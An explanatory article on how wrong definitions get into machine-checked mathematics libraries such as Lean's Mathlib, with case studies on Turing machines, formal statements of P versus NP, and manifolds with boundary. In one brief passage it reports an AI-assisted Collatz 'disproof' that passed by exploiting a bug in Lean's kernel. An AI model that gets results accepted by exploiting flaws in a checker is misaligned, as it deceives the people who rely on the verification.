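# Wrong definitions in machine-checked libraries: how they arise, spread and are found

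## Why a checked library can contain a wrong definition

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. People write the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check long or difficult arguments, and engineers use them to show that software or hardware can never do certain things. The checking is very reliable, but it covers only the reasoning. If someone defines "prime number" wrongly and then proves a theorem about prime numbers, the proof assistant will accept the proof, but the theorem will be about something else. Widely used libraries of checked mathematics have contained definitions that included too much, excluded too much or failed to match the system they described, and theorems that relied on those definitions passed every check.

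### Proof assistants, kernels and libraries

The many proof assistants include Automath, HOL Light, Isabelle, Metamath, Mizar, Rocq (until recently Coq) and Lean (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean is now the most popular of these systems among mathematicians, and most of the recent evidence about wrong definitions comes from it.

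A Lean user writes in a fairly readable language. A program called the elaborator translates this into a much more verbose core logic, in which a proof is a tree of deductions from axioms and known results. A separate program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the ones before it. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaborative project in algebra, describes this division of labour. The elaborator is big and complicated and may well contain mistakes, but a mistake there should only produce a proof that the kernel rejects, so trust in the proofs depends on the kernel.

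*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) notes that the kernel certifies that a theorem's conclusion holds if its hypotheses do, with every term read according to its formal definition. The kernel does not check that the hypotheses are reasonable or that the formal statement matches the claim in the original paper, so a theorem can pass even if it assumes more than its source did.

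Users of proof assistants share their work in libraries so that they don't have to construct the real numbers again for every proof. Lean's main library is Mathlib, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. Someone whose proof needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from Mathlib. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to buying a part off the shelf, because the user can apply a library result with full confidence without understanding its proof. The notes give one caveat, "specification risk", which is the risk that the formal statement may differ from what the mathematician had in mind. Anyone who uses a library result also takes on this risk.

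### What the computer checks in a definition

A theorem needs a proof. A definition needs only to be well formed, which is a much weaker demand.

In *definitions are not proved*, a thread on Lean's chat forum, the newcomer rzeta0 (2024) asked whether a definition could contradict the axioms. Ilmārs Cīrulis replied that definitions only name things, so they cannot contradict anything, and that the biggest risk is naming worthless things. Dan Velleman gave an example of a mistake that Lean does catch. If a definition is declared to be a natural number but the text after `:=` is the claim that a = b, Lean reports a type mismatch and rejects it. Daniel Weber gave an extreme example of what Lean lets through. He defined a statement called `GoldbachConjecture` as 1 + 1 = 2, whereas the real conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean accepts both this definition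 and a one-word proof of it.

This permissiveness is safe for the logic, because an ordinary definition is an abbreviation. *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (Kunčar and Popescu, 2019) gives the usual rule for Isabelle's family of systems: a new constant c may stand for an expression t, provided that t has no free variables and does not contain c. Replacing c with t throughout a proof then gives a longer proof without c. So if a contradiction could be proved with the definition, it could also be proved without it, and the logic was already inconsistent. Even an odd-looking convention such as x/0 = 0 is harmless in this sense, because it cannot change the truth of any formula that doesn't contain division, as Paulson explains in *The concept of definition*.

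But a consistent definition can still be wrong. As Paulson remarks, a formal proof that all widgets are stable is not worth much if there are no widgets, or if everything is stable.

### The circular definition in Isabelle

The argument from abbreviation works only if the system keeps out circular definitions, and for some years Isabelle did not. Isabelle lets users declare a symbol in one place and define it later, separately for each type of object. This is convenient because "+" can mean one thing for numbers and another for polynomials, and someone who invents a new type can extend "+" to it. But it leaves a gap between declaring a symbol and giving it a meaning. Isabelle2005 hardly checked such definitions and accepted a crude circle. Later versions had a proper test, but in 2014 Kunčar and Popescu found a way around it.

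Their example goes like this:

1. Declare a symbol c, with no meaning yet.
2. Define a type τ whose members are the truth value True and the truth value c.
3. Define c as the claim that τ does not have exactly one member.

If c is true, then both members of τ are True, so τ has one member and c is false. If c is false, then τ contains True and False, so it has two members and c is true. Both cases give a contradiction, and every statement follows from a contradiction.

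Isabelle's test of definitions used to track how constants depend on other constants, but it missed dependencies that run through types. The 2016 release introduced a stricter test, which requires that definitions of the same symbol do not overlap and that every chain of dependencies, through types as well as constants, must end. According to Paulson, users lost none of their existing work because of the change.

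This fault was far worse than an ordinary wrong definition because it made everything provable. But it was easier to fix, since circularity can be detected mechanically, whereas no mechanical test can tell whether `GoldbachConjecture` actually states Goldbach's conjecture.

### A false Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the fact that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a short piece of Lean code that appears to state the theorem.

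The first line, `import Mathlib`, loads the library, including its definitions of number and power. The next is `def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=`. `Prop` is Lean's type of propositions, so `FermatsLastTheorem` names a statement, which may be true or false. Because the keyword is `def` and not `theorem`, Lean requires no proof of the statement.

The statement has three parts. `∀ a b c n : ℕ` means "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n", `n ≥ 3 →` means "if n is at least 3, then", and `a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` is the inequality.

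Suppose a Lean file defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the proposition that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n > 2. This reads like the textbook version, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and the two sides are equal when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. The file still compiles because Lean only checks that the text after `:=` is a well-formed proposition, which a false statement can be. However, no proof of the proposition will compile.

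The documentation in *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* describes Mathlib's version of the theorem as the absence of any "nontrivial" natural solution. For exponent 3, *First Reductions Of The Problem* makes this condition explicit by requiring a, b and c all to be non-zero.

Nobody can prove Buzzard's false statement, but it can still do damage as a hypothesis. Because it never holds, any theorem of the form "if `FermatsLastTheorem`, then X" is true whatever X is, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. Whether a wrong definition does damage therefore depends a good deal on where it appears in a theorem.

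### The kinds of error

A misformalized definition is one that the system accepts but whose meaning differs from the concept its name suggests. Paulson discusses the pentagon, a polygon with five sides, which can illustrate two kinds of mistake. If the definition allows sides of length zero, it is too wide, because every triangle and every square is then a pentagon too. A definition that doesn't allow sides to cross is too narrow, because it excludes the five-pointed star, which is a pentagon under the standard definition.

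A degenerate definition is a more drastic failure. It applies to everything, to nothing, or to trivial objects it should exclude. The missing widgets and the universal stability are both examples.

Other errors come from a difference in convention. The zero in Buzzard's example is one. Subtraction is another: on Lean's natural numbers 3 − 5 is 0, because there is no negative number for the answer to be. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean, gives both as typical traps. Lean also numbers the entries of a list from 0, where mathematicians often start at 1, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of defects in the problem sets on which people test theorem-proving software, warns that being off by one can make a statement false or vacuously true. These slips are hard to spot because the formula on the screen looks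 right. (A statement can also go wrong while every definition in it is right, for instance if "for every ε there is a δ" becomes "there is a δ for every ε at once".)

Finally, some definitions describe things outside mathematics, such as a program or a chip, and may not match them. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits got a bogus proof past Lean through its string-slicing function, whose logical description and compiled code disagreed.

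### Faults that are not wrong definitions

A claim that a theorem "is checked in Lean" can fail for other reasons, and tools exist to catch most of them. The proof may be unfinished, because Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing argument. It may also depend on an extra axiom that the user has added, possibly a false one. The command `#print axioms` exposes both problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says the command should list nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

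The kernel itself can also have bugs. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the September release fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models.

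A careful user can guard against these with a tool called comparator, which runs a proof through several independently written kernels and confirms that the theorem it proves matches, definitions included, a statement written beforehand in a trusted file. But a person has to write that file, and the Lean Language Reference still counts human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks. Weber's `GoldbachConjecture` would pass this check. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people announcing results, treats whether the statement is the intended one as a separate question, after compilation and axioms. It warns that it is very easy to write something complicated, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it without having proved the Riemann hypothesis. It recommends having a Lean expert read the statement.

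### Where an error hides and where it blocks a proof

A wrong definition has opposite effects in a theorem's hypotheses and in its conclusion. Suppose a library defines "prime number" wrongly, either by counting 1 as a prime or by leaving out 2, and two familiar theorems use that definition.

| | In a hypothesis: "if p is prime, the square root of p is irrational" | In a conclusion: "every whole number above 1 has a divisor that is prime" |
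|---|---|---|
| **Too wide** (1 counts as prime) | Stronger than intended, and false: the square root of 1 is 1 | Weaker than it looks: 1 divides every number, so the theorem is trivial |
| **Too narrow** (2 does not count as prime) | Weaker than it looks: true, but silent about the square root of 2 | Stronger than intended, and false: 4 has no such divisor |

The two weak cells are the dangerous ones, because the theorem is true, the proof goes through (often more easily than it should), and the screen shows the same result as it would for a correct definition. In the extreme case, as with Paulson's widgets, the hypothesis is so narrow that nothing satisfies it, or the conclusion is so wide that everything does. In the two strong cells, somebody tries to prove the theorem and cannot. Sooner or later they try p = 1 and then check the definition. Buzzard's example is a strong case, because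 "natural number" appears in a hypothesis and is wider than the "positive whole number" that Fermat's theorem needs. *FormalRx* (2026), a paper on errors in the automatic translation of mathematics into Lean, makes much the same distinction between over-weakened statements, whose proofs become trivial, and over-strengthened statements, whose proofs become impossible.

The rule needs some care in use. If the stronger theorem happens to be true, the author may prove more than planned and never notice the slip. Negation swaps the rows. For example, "no square number is prime" is false under the wide definition, which counts 1 as prime, because 1 is a square. A failed proof is a warning only when somebody attempts the proof and expects to succeed. Nobody is surprised when an open conjecture has no proof, so a false version can remain in a collection for a long time.

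A library definition usually appears in many theorems, in both hypotheses and conclusions, which gives some protection against errors. In the table, someone who left out 2 could still prove the theorem about square roots, but would get stuck on the one about divisors. Definitions that appear in few theorems, or only in hypotheses or only in conclusions, lack this protection.

### How much there is to read

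The other protection is for people to read the definitions, but there are a great many. According to Hales, Mathlib had nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code in October 2026. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counted 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August, many of them automatically generated, along with 60 reviewers. At one minute per definition, reading 135,000 definitions would take 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and a minute is not long for a definition that depends on a dozen others. Mathlib is also more carefully maintained than other Lean code. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, mentions one collaborator who took up Lean in March and has since produced several million lines of it with AI help.

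A reader who cares about one theorem can skip nearly all of the library, including the proofs, which the kernel has checked. They need to read only the theorem's statement and its definition dependencies, which are the definitions it mentions, the definitions those mention, and so on. In a good case the list is short. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026), about a deep result on Fourier series, gathers the main statements and every new definition they need into one file of 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the whole project. The file doesn't include Mathlib's own definitions, so a reader who checks only those lines is trusting that Mathlib's are correct.

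When Mathlib lacks the concepts a statement needs, the statement can depend on many new definitions. Buzzard's Xena post cites a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. The statement alone relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

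## Turing machines with infinitely many states, and the statement of P versus NP

P versus NP is an open question about which problems a computer can solve quickly. Stating it formally requires definitions of a Turing machine, the class P and the class NP. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has finitely many states, and at each step the current state and the symbol it is reading determine what it writes and which state comes next. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some Turing machine solves within a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, complexity theorists usually count these problems as "feasibly decidable". NP contains the problems for which a machine can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time, given a short certificate. For example, if the question is whether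 three colours are enough for a map, the certificate is a colouring.

"Finitely many", "short" and "length of the input" are easy to overlook in these sentences, and Lean code has omitted each of them at some point.

### A machine that solves the halting problem

In July 2020 Pim Spelier and Daan van Gent wanted to define P and NP using the Turing machines already in Mathlib. In *Computability by Turing machines*, a thread on Lean's chat forum, Spelier (2020) reported that TM2, one of Mathlib's machine types, seemed too powerful.

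TM2 keeps its data on stacks instead of a tape. Its program consists of labelled blocks of instructions, and the machine stores the current label and an internal state of some type σ. One instruction pushes the symbol f(s) onto a stack, where s is the current state and f is any function from σ to the stack's alphabet. If σ is finite, f is a finite table. But the definition also allowed σ to be infinite, and Spelier pointed out that if σ is the natural numbers, the machine can "compute" an f that is not computable.

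The halting problem makes a good example. It asks whether a given program ever stops, and Turing proved that no ordinary machine answers it correctly for every program. Number the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let h(n) be 1 if program n stops and 0 if it doesn't. Give the machine the number n as a stack of n marks. It then works as follows:

1. Start in state 0.
2. Pop a mark and add 1 to the state, until the stack is empty. The state is now n.
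3. Push h(n) onto the output stack and stop.

This takes about n steps, so the time is linear in the length of the input. If the input is in binary, the machine can double the state and add the next digit, and the time is linear in the number of digits. (Strictly, the state also needs a flag to record that the stack is empty, but σ can just as well be a type of pairs.)

Lean accepts h because a Lean function need not come with an algorithm. Any other function from the natural numbers to the alphabet could replace h. If somebody defined P with these machines, every problem would belong to P, and P = NP would have a short proof.

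Turing's theorem covers only machines with finite programs, so none of this contradicts it. A commenter on The Brains Blog had already concluded in 2008 that, without the finiteness conditions, some machine solves the halting problem for ordinary machines.

### Whose job it was to require finiteness

Mario Carneiro, one of Mathlib's founders, replied that the file defined a machine over whatever types the user supplied, for people to use as their application required, and that as far as he remembered it did not define "computable". To define computability by Turing machine, a user would write that f is computable if *there exist* a finite alphabet, a finite set of states and a machine over them that returns f(n) on input n. Mathlib's main definition of a computable function, in another file, builds functions up from simple operations on numbers and doesn't use Turing machines, so the problem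 could not affect it. Carneiro planned to prove the two notions equivalent, and said that this theorem would contain all the necessary finiteness assumptions.

He also left the types open because it is convenient to describe a concrete machine's states with an infinite type, and then prove that the machine reaches only finitely many of them. Mathlib had a predicate, `supports`, for stating this.

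Users could also have read about the requirement in the opening comment of Mathlib's *Turing machines*, which describes the types as "essentially finite", allows infinite ones "for technical reasons", and mentions proving that only finitely many values ever come into play. TM2 was a building block with a documented condition on its use, so it seems wrong to call it a misformalized definition. But Lean didn't check the condition, because it was stated in a comment.

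In the same exchange, however, Spelier found that for TM2 `supports` covered only the labels, not the internal state σ. The halting machine above needs only one or two labels, because only its σ is infinite. A machine could therefore satisfy `supports` and still solve the halting problem. Carneiro agreed that σ had to be finite too, and suggested simply requiring a finite type.

Mathlib's own code did not at first meet the condition. For any given partial recursive function, the library contains a Turing machine that simulates it, which is half of the equivalence Carneiro had in mind. Mathlib's *feat(computability/tm_to_partrec): prove finiteness*, the note on a later change, explains that earlier versions proved the machine's output correct but gave it an infinite state space. The change added a proof that the machine is in fact finite. Until then, the existence of such a machine meant little,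 because machines with infinitely many states can compute any function.

### From machines to a definition of NP

Spelier announced that he and van Gent would write their own definition with a finite state set. Mathlib now has such a definition, FinTM2, which Mathlib's *Computable functions* documents. It requires a TM2 machine to have finitely many stacks, labels and internal states. The comment reads "Each internal stack is finite", but the code requires a finite alphabet only for the input stack. This is harmless because a machine with finitely many labels and states can push only finitely many different symbols, so only the input needs a separate condition, as Carneiro had observed in 2020.

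The next definition up, `TM2ComputableInPolyTime`, takes a function f and encodings of its inputs and outputs as lists of symbols. It consists of a FinTM2 machine, a polynomial, and a proof that the machine turns the encoding of each input a into the encoding of f(a) within the number of steps the polynomial allows. Bolton Bailey described it in 2024 as essentially a formalization of P.

Bailey made this remark in *Formalise the proposition P ≠NP*, a thread started by Mr Proof (2024), who had not seen a formal statement of the conjecture anywhere. Mr Proof's sketch repeated the 2020 problem by letting an algorithm apply an arbitrary function at each step, and Mr Proof noted that this was probably invalid. Martin Dvořák predicted that P would be relatively easy to define in Mathlib and that NP would be a challenge. Daniel Weber, who wrote the false `GoldbachConjecture`, thought NP should be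 "fairly trivial". A week later he posted an attempt, called it a mess and asked whether it looked correct.

In Weber's version a certificate was a list of Booleans, and the checking machine had a number of steps polynomial in the length of the problem instance. Bailey proposed allowing certificates of any type. Over the following days, members of the thread found three faults in Bailey's drafts:

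- **An unlinked time bound.** The draft had a field called `time`, but it used `TM2ComputableInTime` for the verifier, and that structure contains a time function of its own. As Weber noticed, nothing connected the two. The verifier could take as long as it liked whatever `time` was.
- **The certificate counted as input.** Weber also noticed that the length in the time bound included the certificate, so a longer certificate bought more time. Without a separate limit on its length, even the halting problem qualifies. The certificate for "this program stops" is a complete record of the run, and a machine can check the record in time polynomial in the record's own length.
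- **A claim that is false for finite types.** The next draft limited the certificate's length, and ended with the statement that P ≠ NP for every type of problem input. Jz Pan objected that this fails if the type is finite. Edward van de Meent explained why: a machine can store the answers to finitely many questions in a table, so every problem on such a type is in P.

The first two faults make NP too large. Either would have allowed an easy proof of P ≠ NP, because the halting problem would be in NP but not in P. The third makes the conjecture false as stated, so at worst somebody would have wasted time trying to prove it.

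### An encoding that contains the answer

Bailey's last draft had a further problem that nobody in the thread mentioned, and it comes from how Mathlib treats encodings.

Mathlib does not require an encoding to be computable. In 2024, `TM2ComputableInPolyTime` used the structure `FinEncoding`, which required a finite alphabet and a decoding function that recovers each object from its string. The current version allows any function from the inputs to lists of symbols as an encoding, even one that maps two different inputs to the same list.

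So the encoding can contain the answer that the machine is supposed to compute. Suppose that the inputs are program numbers, and encode n as the symbol h(n) followed by the binary digits of n. Decoding only requires dropping the first symbol. A finite machine can read the first symbol, clear the rest and output what it read. Relative to this encoding, the halting problem is solvable in linear time, and the definition of FinTM2 does not rule this out. Under the current definition, a cruder encoding also works, in which each input is encoded as the encoding of its answer. The machine that returns its input unchanged, which Mathlib supplies as `idComputer`, then "computes" any function that has a finite output alphabet.

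Requiring encodings to be computable is the obvious repair, but it is circular, because "computable" has no meaning for functions on an arbitrary type until the type has an encoding. Carneiro ran into this problem in the thread started by Kolichala (2022), *Is `to_partrec.code` actually efficient?*. Mathlib's older class of encodings requires that decoding a number and encoding the result again be primitive recursive, which is a strong form of computability. Carneiro remarked that one can't express anything else about the encoding and decoding functions in general, because they become primitive recursive more or less by definition.

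An encoding can also be wrong because it makes strings exponentially long, so that an exponential algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of its input. Kolichala believed that Mathlib's encoding of lists had this defect, which didn't matter for its original purpose of studying computability alone. Carneiro calculated that if an encoding of pairs doubles the size of the left-hand item, n nested pairs multiply it by 2ⁿ. He suggested writing the length of the first item in front of the pair, in a form that adds only about 2 log|a| symbols for an item of length |a|.

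Readers can inspect an encoding that a theorem names, but Bailey's last draft left the certificate's encoding unnamed. It counted a problem as in NP if there existed *some* type of certificates, *some* encoding of them and a polynomial-time verifier. Anyone proving that a problem is in NP could therefore choose the encoding. For any problem f, let the certificates be f's inputs, and encode a certificate y as its usual string plus one extra symbol that gives the answer f(y). The verifier accepts the pair (x, y) if y equals x and the extra symbol is "yes". It runs in polynomial time, the encoded certificate is one symbol longer than x, and x has an acceptable certificate exactly when f(x) is "yes". So every problem is in NP, including the halting problem, and P ≠ NP follows immediately for ordinary strings.

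At least one published statement had a fault with the same effect. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a repository of formal statements of the seven prize problems, lists a September 2026 repair to its certificate encoding with the explanation "every language was in NP", where a language is a yes-or-no problem about strings. Certificates are now strings over a finite alphabet. Joseph (2025), in *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, had released what appears to be an early version of the same collection in March 2025 and asked the forum to look for mistakes, particularly in P versus NP. Respondents found many mistakes, all in the other problems.

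Anyone who changes a statement in the repository is now asked to add a test showing that the new version is not trivially provable or refutable. The repository also lists P = NP and P ≠ NP as separate targets. A single target, "P = NP or P ≠ NP", would be useless because it is true by logic alone.

### The statement in Formal Conjectures

In September 2025, Bailey (2025) suggested in *Algorithms and Complexity Theory* that Google DeepMind's collection, *Formal Conjectures*, include P versus NP, and noted that Mathlib apparently had no definition of a complexity class. In November, Bailey returned to Mr Proof's thread with an implementation, asked whether anyone could see a problem with it, and got Weber's permission to reuse the 2024 code. The collection it was joining had 2,615 statements by May 2026, of which 1,029 were open conjectures.

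The file, Google DeepMind's *Conjectures in Complexity Theory*, removes the freedom to rig an input type's encoding, which caused trouble in 2024, by defining a decision problem as a function from lists of Booleans to Booleans. There are infinitely many such lists, so the objection about finite types no longer applies either. The documentation defines NP as Arora and Barak's textbook does. A problem L is in NP if there are a polynomial p and a polynomial-time machine such that L(x) is true exactly when the machine accepts (x, w) for some w of length at most p(|x|). Applying the statement to graphs or formulas still requires encoding them as Boolean lists, and the file's only comment on how to do this is that it is "implicitly assuming the usual encodings" (spelling corrected).

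Nobody reported an error in this version in the November discussion. One participant, Palalansoukî, proposed a much shorter alternative that replaces machines with a set of rules generating the polynomial-time functions on natural numbers. In this version, P ≠ NP is expressed as the claim that no such function decides whether certain quadratic equations have solutions, a problem known to be NP-complete (as hard as any problem in NP). Dvořák had argued against such statements in 2024, because their equivalence to P ≠ NP depends on a theorem that nobody has checked in the same file. Palalansoukî later avoided this objection by adding direct definitions of P and NP in the same style. But a reader must then accept that the rules generate the right functions, which is harder to see than with a definition based on a machine with a step counter.

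DeepMind's file also states three easy facts about the classes, each with a proof sketch: the complement of a problem in P is in P, P is a subset of NP, and P is a subset of coNP, the class of problems whose complements are in NP. In *Complexity Theory in CSLib*, Bailey (2025) wanted to prove known relationships like these to confirm that the definitions were correct. (CSLib is a Lean library for computer science.) The idea is sensible, but these three facts are weak tests. P is a subset of NP even if NP contains every problem, so all the too-wide versions of NP would have passed.

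The Cook–Levin theorem provides the needed limit on which problems can be in NP. Part of the theorem is that every problem in NP reduces in polynomial time to SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A computer can solve SAT by trying every assignment, so if the halting problem were in NP, the theorem would be false and any attempt to prove it would fail.

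### Libraries with statements that a reader can audit

In June 2026 the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* advised against attacking P versus NP through Lean because complexity theory is "very messy to formulate technically". Its author had failed to get an AI to produce a full Lean proof even that P is closed under complement. One commenter saw no reason why the field should be particularly hard to formalize, and later work supports the commenter. By September, *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026) had proved the closure result, the Cook–Levin theorem and 73 completeness results across 14 classes. Anthropic's Claude helped write the Lean code, while the two researchers took responsibility for the definitions.

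They also surveyed other libraries. Neither Mathlib nor CSLib defined a complexity class, but four others did, two in Isabelle, one in Rocq and one in Lean. Senellart and Gnatenko excluded further projects that advertised machine-checked complexity results, after confirming that the main theorems were unproved or vacuous. Some of these theorems reduced to "true", and others relied on complexity classes that the project had introduced as axioms without defining.

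*Complexitylib*, the Lean library among the four, had 29 classes at the time of the survey. Its motto is "Statements you can audit, proofs you don't have to." Definitions go into short files named `Defs`, theorem statements into a second layer, and proofs into `Internal` modules that the reader can skip. The machines follow Arora and Barak's textbook. Encoders must be executable, which prevents the worst of the encoding problem because no executable encoder can output h(n). The library also proves the Cook–Levin theorem, so its definition of NP has passed the stronger test.

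Senellart and Gnatenko's definitions don't use machines. In their library, an instance of a problem is a finite structure, such as a graph, and a problem is a property that doesn't change when the elements are renamed. NP consists of the properties that can be expressed by a sentence of the form "there exist relations such that…", followed by a condition in ordinary first-order logic. For example, a graph is bipartite if there exists a set X of vertices such that every edge has exactly one end in X. Ronald Fagin proved in the 1970s that these are exactly the properties in NP under the usual machine definition. The set X acts as the certificate. Its size needs no separate bound, because a relation between k elements of an n-element structure contains at most nᵏ tuples. The definition also needs neither a clock, which could be connected wrongly, nor a certificate encoding, which could be abused.

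The disadvantage is that a reader who knows NP from a textbook won't recognise the definition. To connect the two, the library proves that its NP consists of the problems that reduce to deciding whether a given nondeterministic machine accepts its input within a given number of steps. The machine is part of the instance, which is finite, so it cannot have infinitely many states. Without a clock, the logical library also cannot state that more time allows machines to solve more problems, a result that Complexitylib can prove.

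Senellart and Gnatenko made a choice much like Carneiro's. They left finiteness out of their type of decision problems and imposed it later, in the notions that use the type. But anyone who defines a complexity class in their library must prove that membership depends only on finite structures, and Lean rejects the definition if the proof is missing. Mathlib's Turing machine file had only a comment where this requirement would go.

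Encodings remain the weak point. For users who start from lists or formulas, the logical library requires a proof that the encoded structure is at most polynomially larger or smaller than the original, which rules out wasteful encodings. But it doesn't limit how long the encoding takes to compute, so an encoder could still solve a hard but decidable problem and write the answer into the structure. Senellart and Gnatenko acknowledge that the library doesn't measure this time, and point out that machine models face the same difficulty, because somebody has to write a graph out as a string before the machine starts.

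## Mathlib's manifolds with boundary: a definition that admitted too much

Mario Carneiro left finiteness out of Mathlib's Turing machines on purpose, and the omission was mentioned in a comment in the file. Mathlib's definition of a manifold with boundary was also deliberately general, but contributors built on it for years before some concluded that it included objects it shouldn't.

A manifold is a space that looks flat close up, like the surface of the Earth. No single flat map shows the whole Earth properly, but an atlas of overlapping maps does. Mathematicians call each map a chart. If the formulas for converting between overlapping charts are smooth, meaning that one can differentiate them any number of times, the manifold is smooth and one can do calculus on it.

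A disc that includes its edge is a manifold with boundary, because near the edge it looks like a half-plane. A solid square also has corners, where it looks like a quadrant, the region where x and y are both at least 0. *Elements of Differential Geometry in Lean* (Bordg and Cavalleri, 2021) gives the general textbook form of these regions as [0,∞)ˡ × ℝⁿ⁻ˡ, where l of the n coordinates cannot be negative and the others can be any real number. There is no boundary if l = 0, an ordinary boundary if l = 1, and a corner if l is 2 or more.

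### The weakest conditions that served

Sébastien Gouëzel's definition in Mathlib is more abstract. A "model with corners" consists of a vector space E, a space H that the manifold resembles close up, and a map I that embeds H in E. For the disc, E is the plane, H is the half-plane and I leaves every point where it is. The part of E that I maps H onto is called the range. In *Jerome Hofstetter, manifold question*, a forum thread started by the physics student Hofstetter (2025), Gouëzel explained that he used a map instead of making H a subset of E so that H could equal E in the most common case. Lean treats "the subset of the plane containing every point" as a different type from the plane, which would complicate that case.

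The old code in Mathlib required I and its inverse to be continuous, and put two conditions on the range:

- **Derivatives are unique.** A derivative is a linear map that approximates a function near a point. If the range were a line in the plane, the function's values on it would not show how the function changes across the line, and many linear maps would fit equally well.
- **Every point is a limit of interior points.** For a twice continuously differentiable function, the order of differentiation doesn't matter at interior points, and this condition extends the rule to the boundary.

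Half-planes and quadrants satisfy both conditions, and so do many stranger shapes. The comment above the code read, "If further conditions turn out to be useful, they can be added here." Rothgang (2026) says in *Differential geometry in Mathlib* that the second condition was added later.

Mathlib works this way partly so that a single set of theorems covers many kinds of manifold: finite- or infinite-dimensional, with or without corners, over the real, complex or p-adic numbers. (The p-adic numbers are number systems, one for each prime p, in which two whole numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference.) Mathlib also omits two conditions that some textbooks impose, including the Hausdorff condition that any two points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, so anyone who states the Poincaré conjecture with these manifolds has to add it. Rothgang, a Mathlib maintainer with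 a doctorate in differential geometry, knows of no textbook with such a general definition, so a reviewer had no standard text to check it against.

### Complex manifolds that were not real manifolds

In *Fixing the definition of models with corners* (29 April 2025), Rothgang called the definition "wrong, in the sense of being too general". In ordinary mathematics, every complex manifold is also a real manifold with twice as many dimensions. Under Mathlib's definition this could fail, because derivatives can be unique over the complex numbers without being unique over the real numbers.

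For example, the complex numbers x + iy with x ≥ 0 and |y| ≤ x² form a spike with its tip at 0. A complex derivative is multiplication by a single complex number, so it is determined by how the function changes in one direction, which the spike provides. A real derivative on the plane needs two directions. The function f(x + iy) = y therefore has two real derivatives at the tip. One is f itself, because f is a real linear map. The other is the zero map, because |y| is at most x² on the spike, which is negligible compared with x near the tip.

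The spike satisfies both of the old conditions over the complex numbers but fails the first one over the real numbers. The statement that complex manifolds are real manifolds was therefore false under the old definition.

### A fractal boundary

Floris van Doorn, another major contributor to Mathlib's geometry, brought up the Koch snowflake in Rothgang's thread. The snowflake starts as an equilateral triangle. The middle third of each side is replaced with two sides of a smaller triangle pointing outwards, and this is repeated forever on every new side. The boundary has infinite length and no tangent line anywhere.

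Van Doorn believed that the snowflake and its interior were a manifold under Mathlib's definition. Gouëzel first answered that this was no problem, because the shape wasn't a *smooth* manifold. Van Doorn pointed out that the snowflake could serve as its own model, with one chart. Smoothness is a condition on the conversions between charts, and with one chart the only conversion leaves every point unchanged, so the condition is met. Gouëzel then agreed.

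### The comb

In June, Gouëzel himself supplied the most important example, which concerns Riemannian manifolds. A Riemannian metric assigns a length to each direction of travel at each point, which makes it possible to measure the lengths of paths. The distance between two points is the greatest lower bound of the lengths of the paths between them. This distance should agree with the manifold's existing topology, which describes which points are near which.

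A comb has teeth that hang from a bar at height 1 and end at height 0. One tooth is at x = 0 and the others are at x = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The ends of the teeth at x = 0 and x = 1/n are 1/n apart in the plane, but a path between them inside the comb has to go up one tooth, along the bar and down the other, a distance of 1 + 1/n + 1 = 2 + 1/n. So as n grows, the ends of the teeth converge to (0, 0) in the original topology, but their Riemannian distance from it is always more than 2.

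The teeth need a little width to satisfy the condition about interior points. Even then, the literal comb fails another part of the old definition, which required the inverse of I to be continuous on all of E. Applying that inverse and then I would turn the short straight segment between the ends of two teeth near (0, 0) into a path joining the same ends that stays inside the comb and near (0, 0), and no such path exists.

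A wavy strip avoids this problem. It consists of the point (0, 0) and all points with x > 0 and |y − x·sin(1/x)| ≤ x/2. The strip swings up and down infinitely often as it narrows towards its tip at (0, 0). Where sin(1/x) is 1, the whole strip lies at least x/2 above the x-axis, and where sin(1/x) is −1, it lies at least x/2 below. A path to the tip therefore has to keep climbing and descending, and the climbs add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite sum. This makes the tip infinitely far from every other point in the Riemannian distance. The strip meets all the old conditions, so the theorem Gouëzel wanted was false under the old definition.

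### The argument over the repair

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Gouëzel had suggested a convexity condition before Rothgang opened the thread, but Rothgang and van Doorn had since decided it was too strong. The boundary of a complex manifold can be curved, and complex changes of coordinates are too rigid to straighten every curve, so some legitimate examples might have no convex model.

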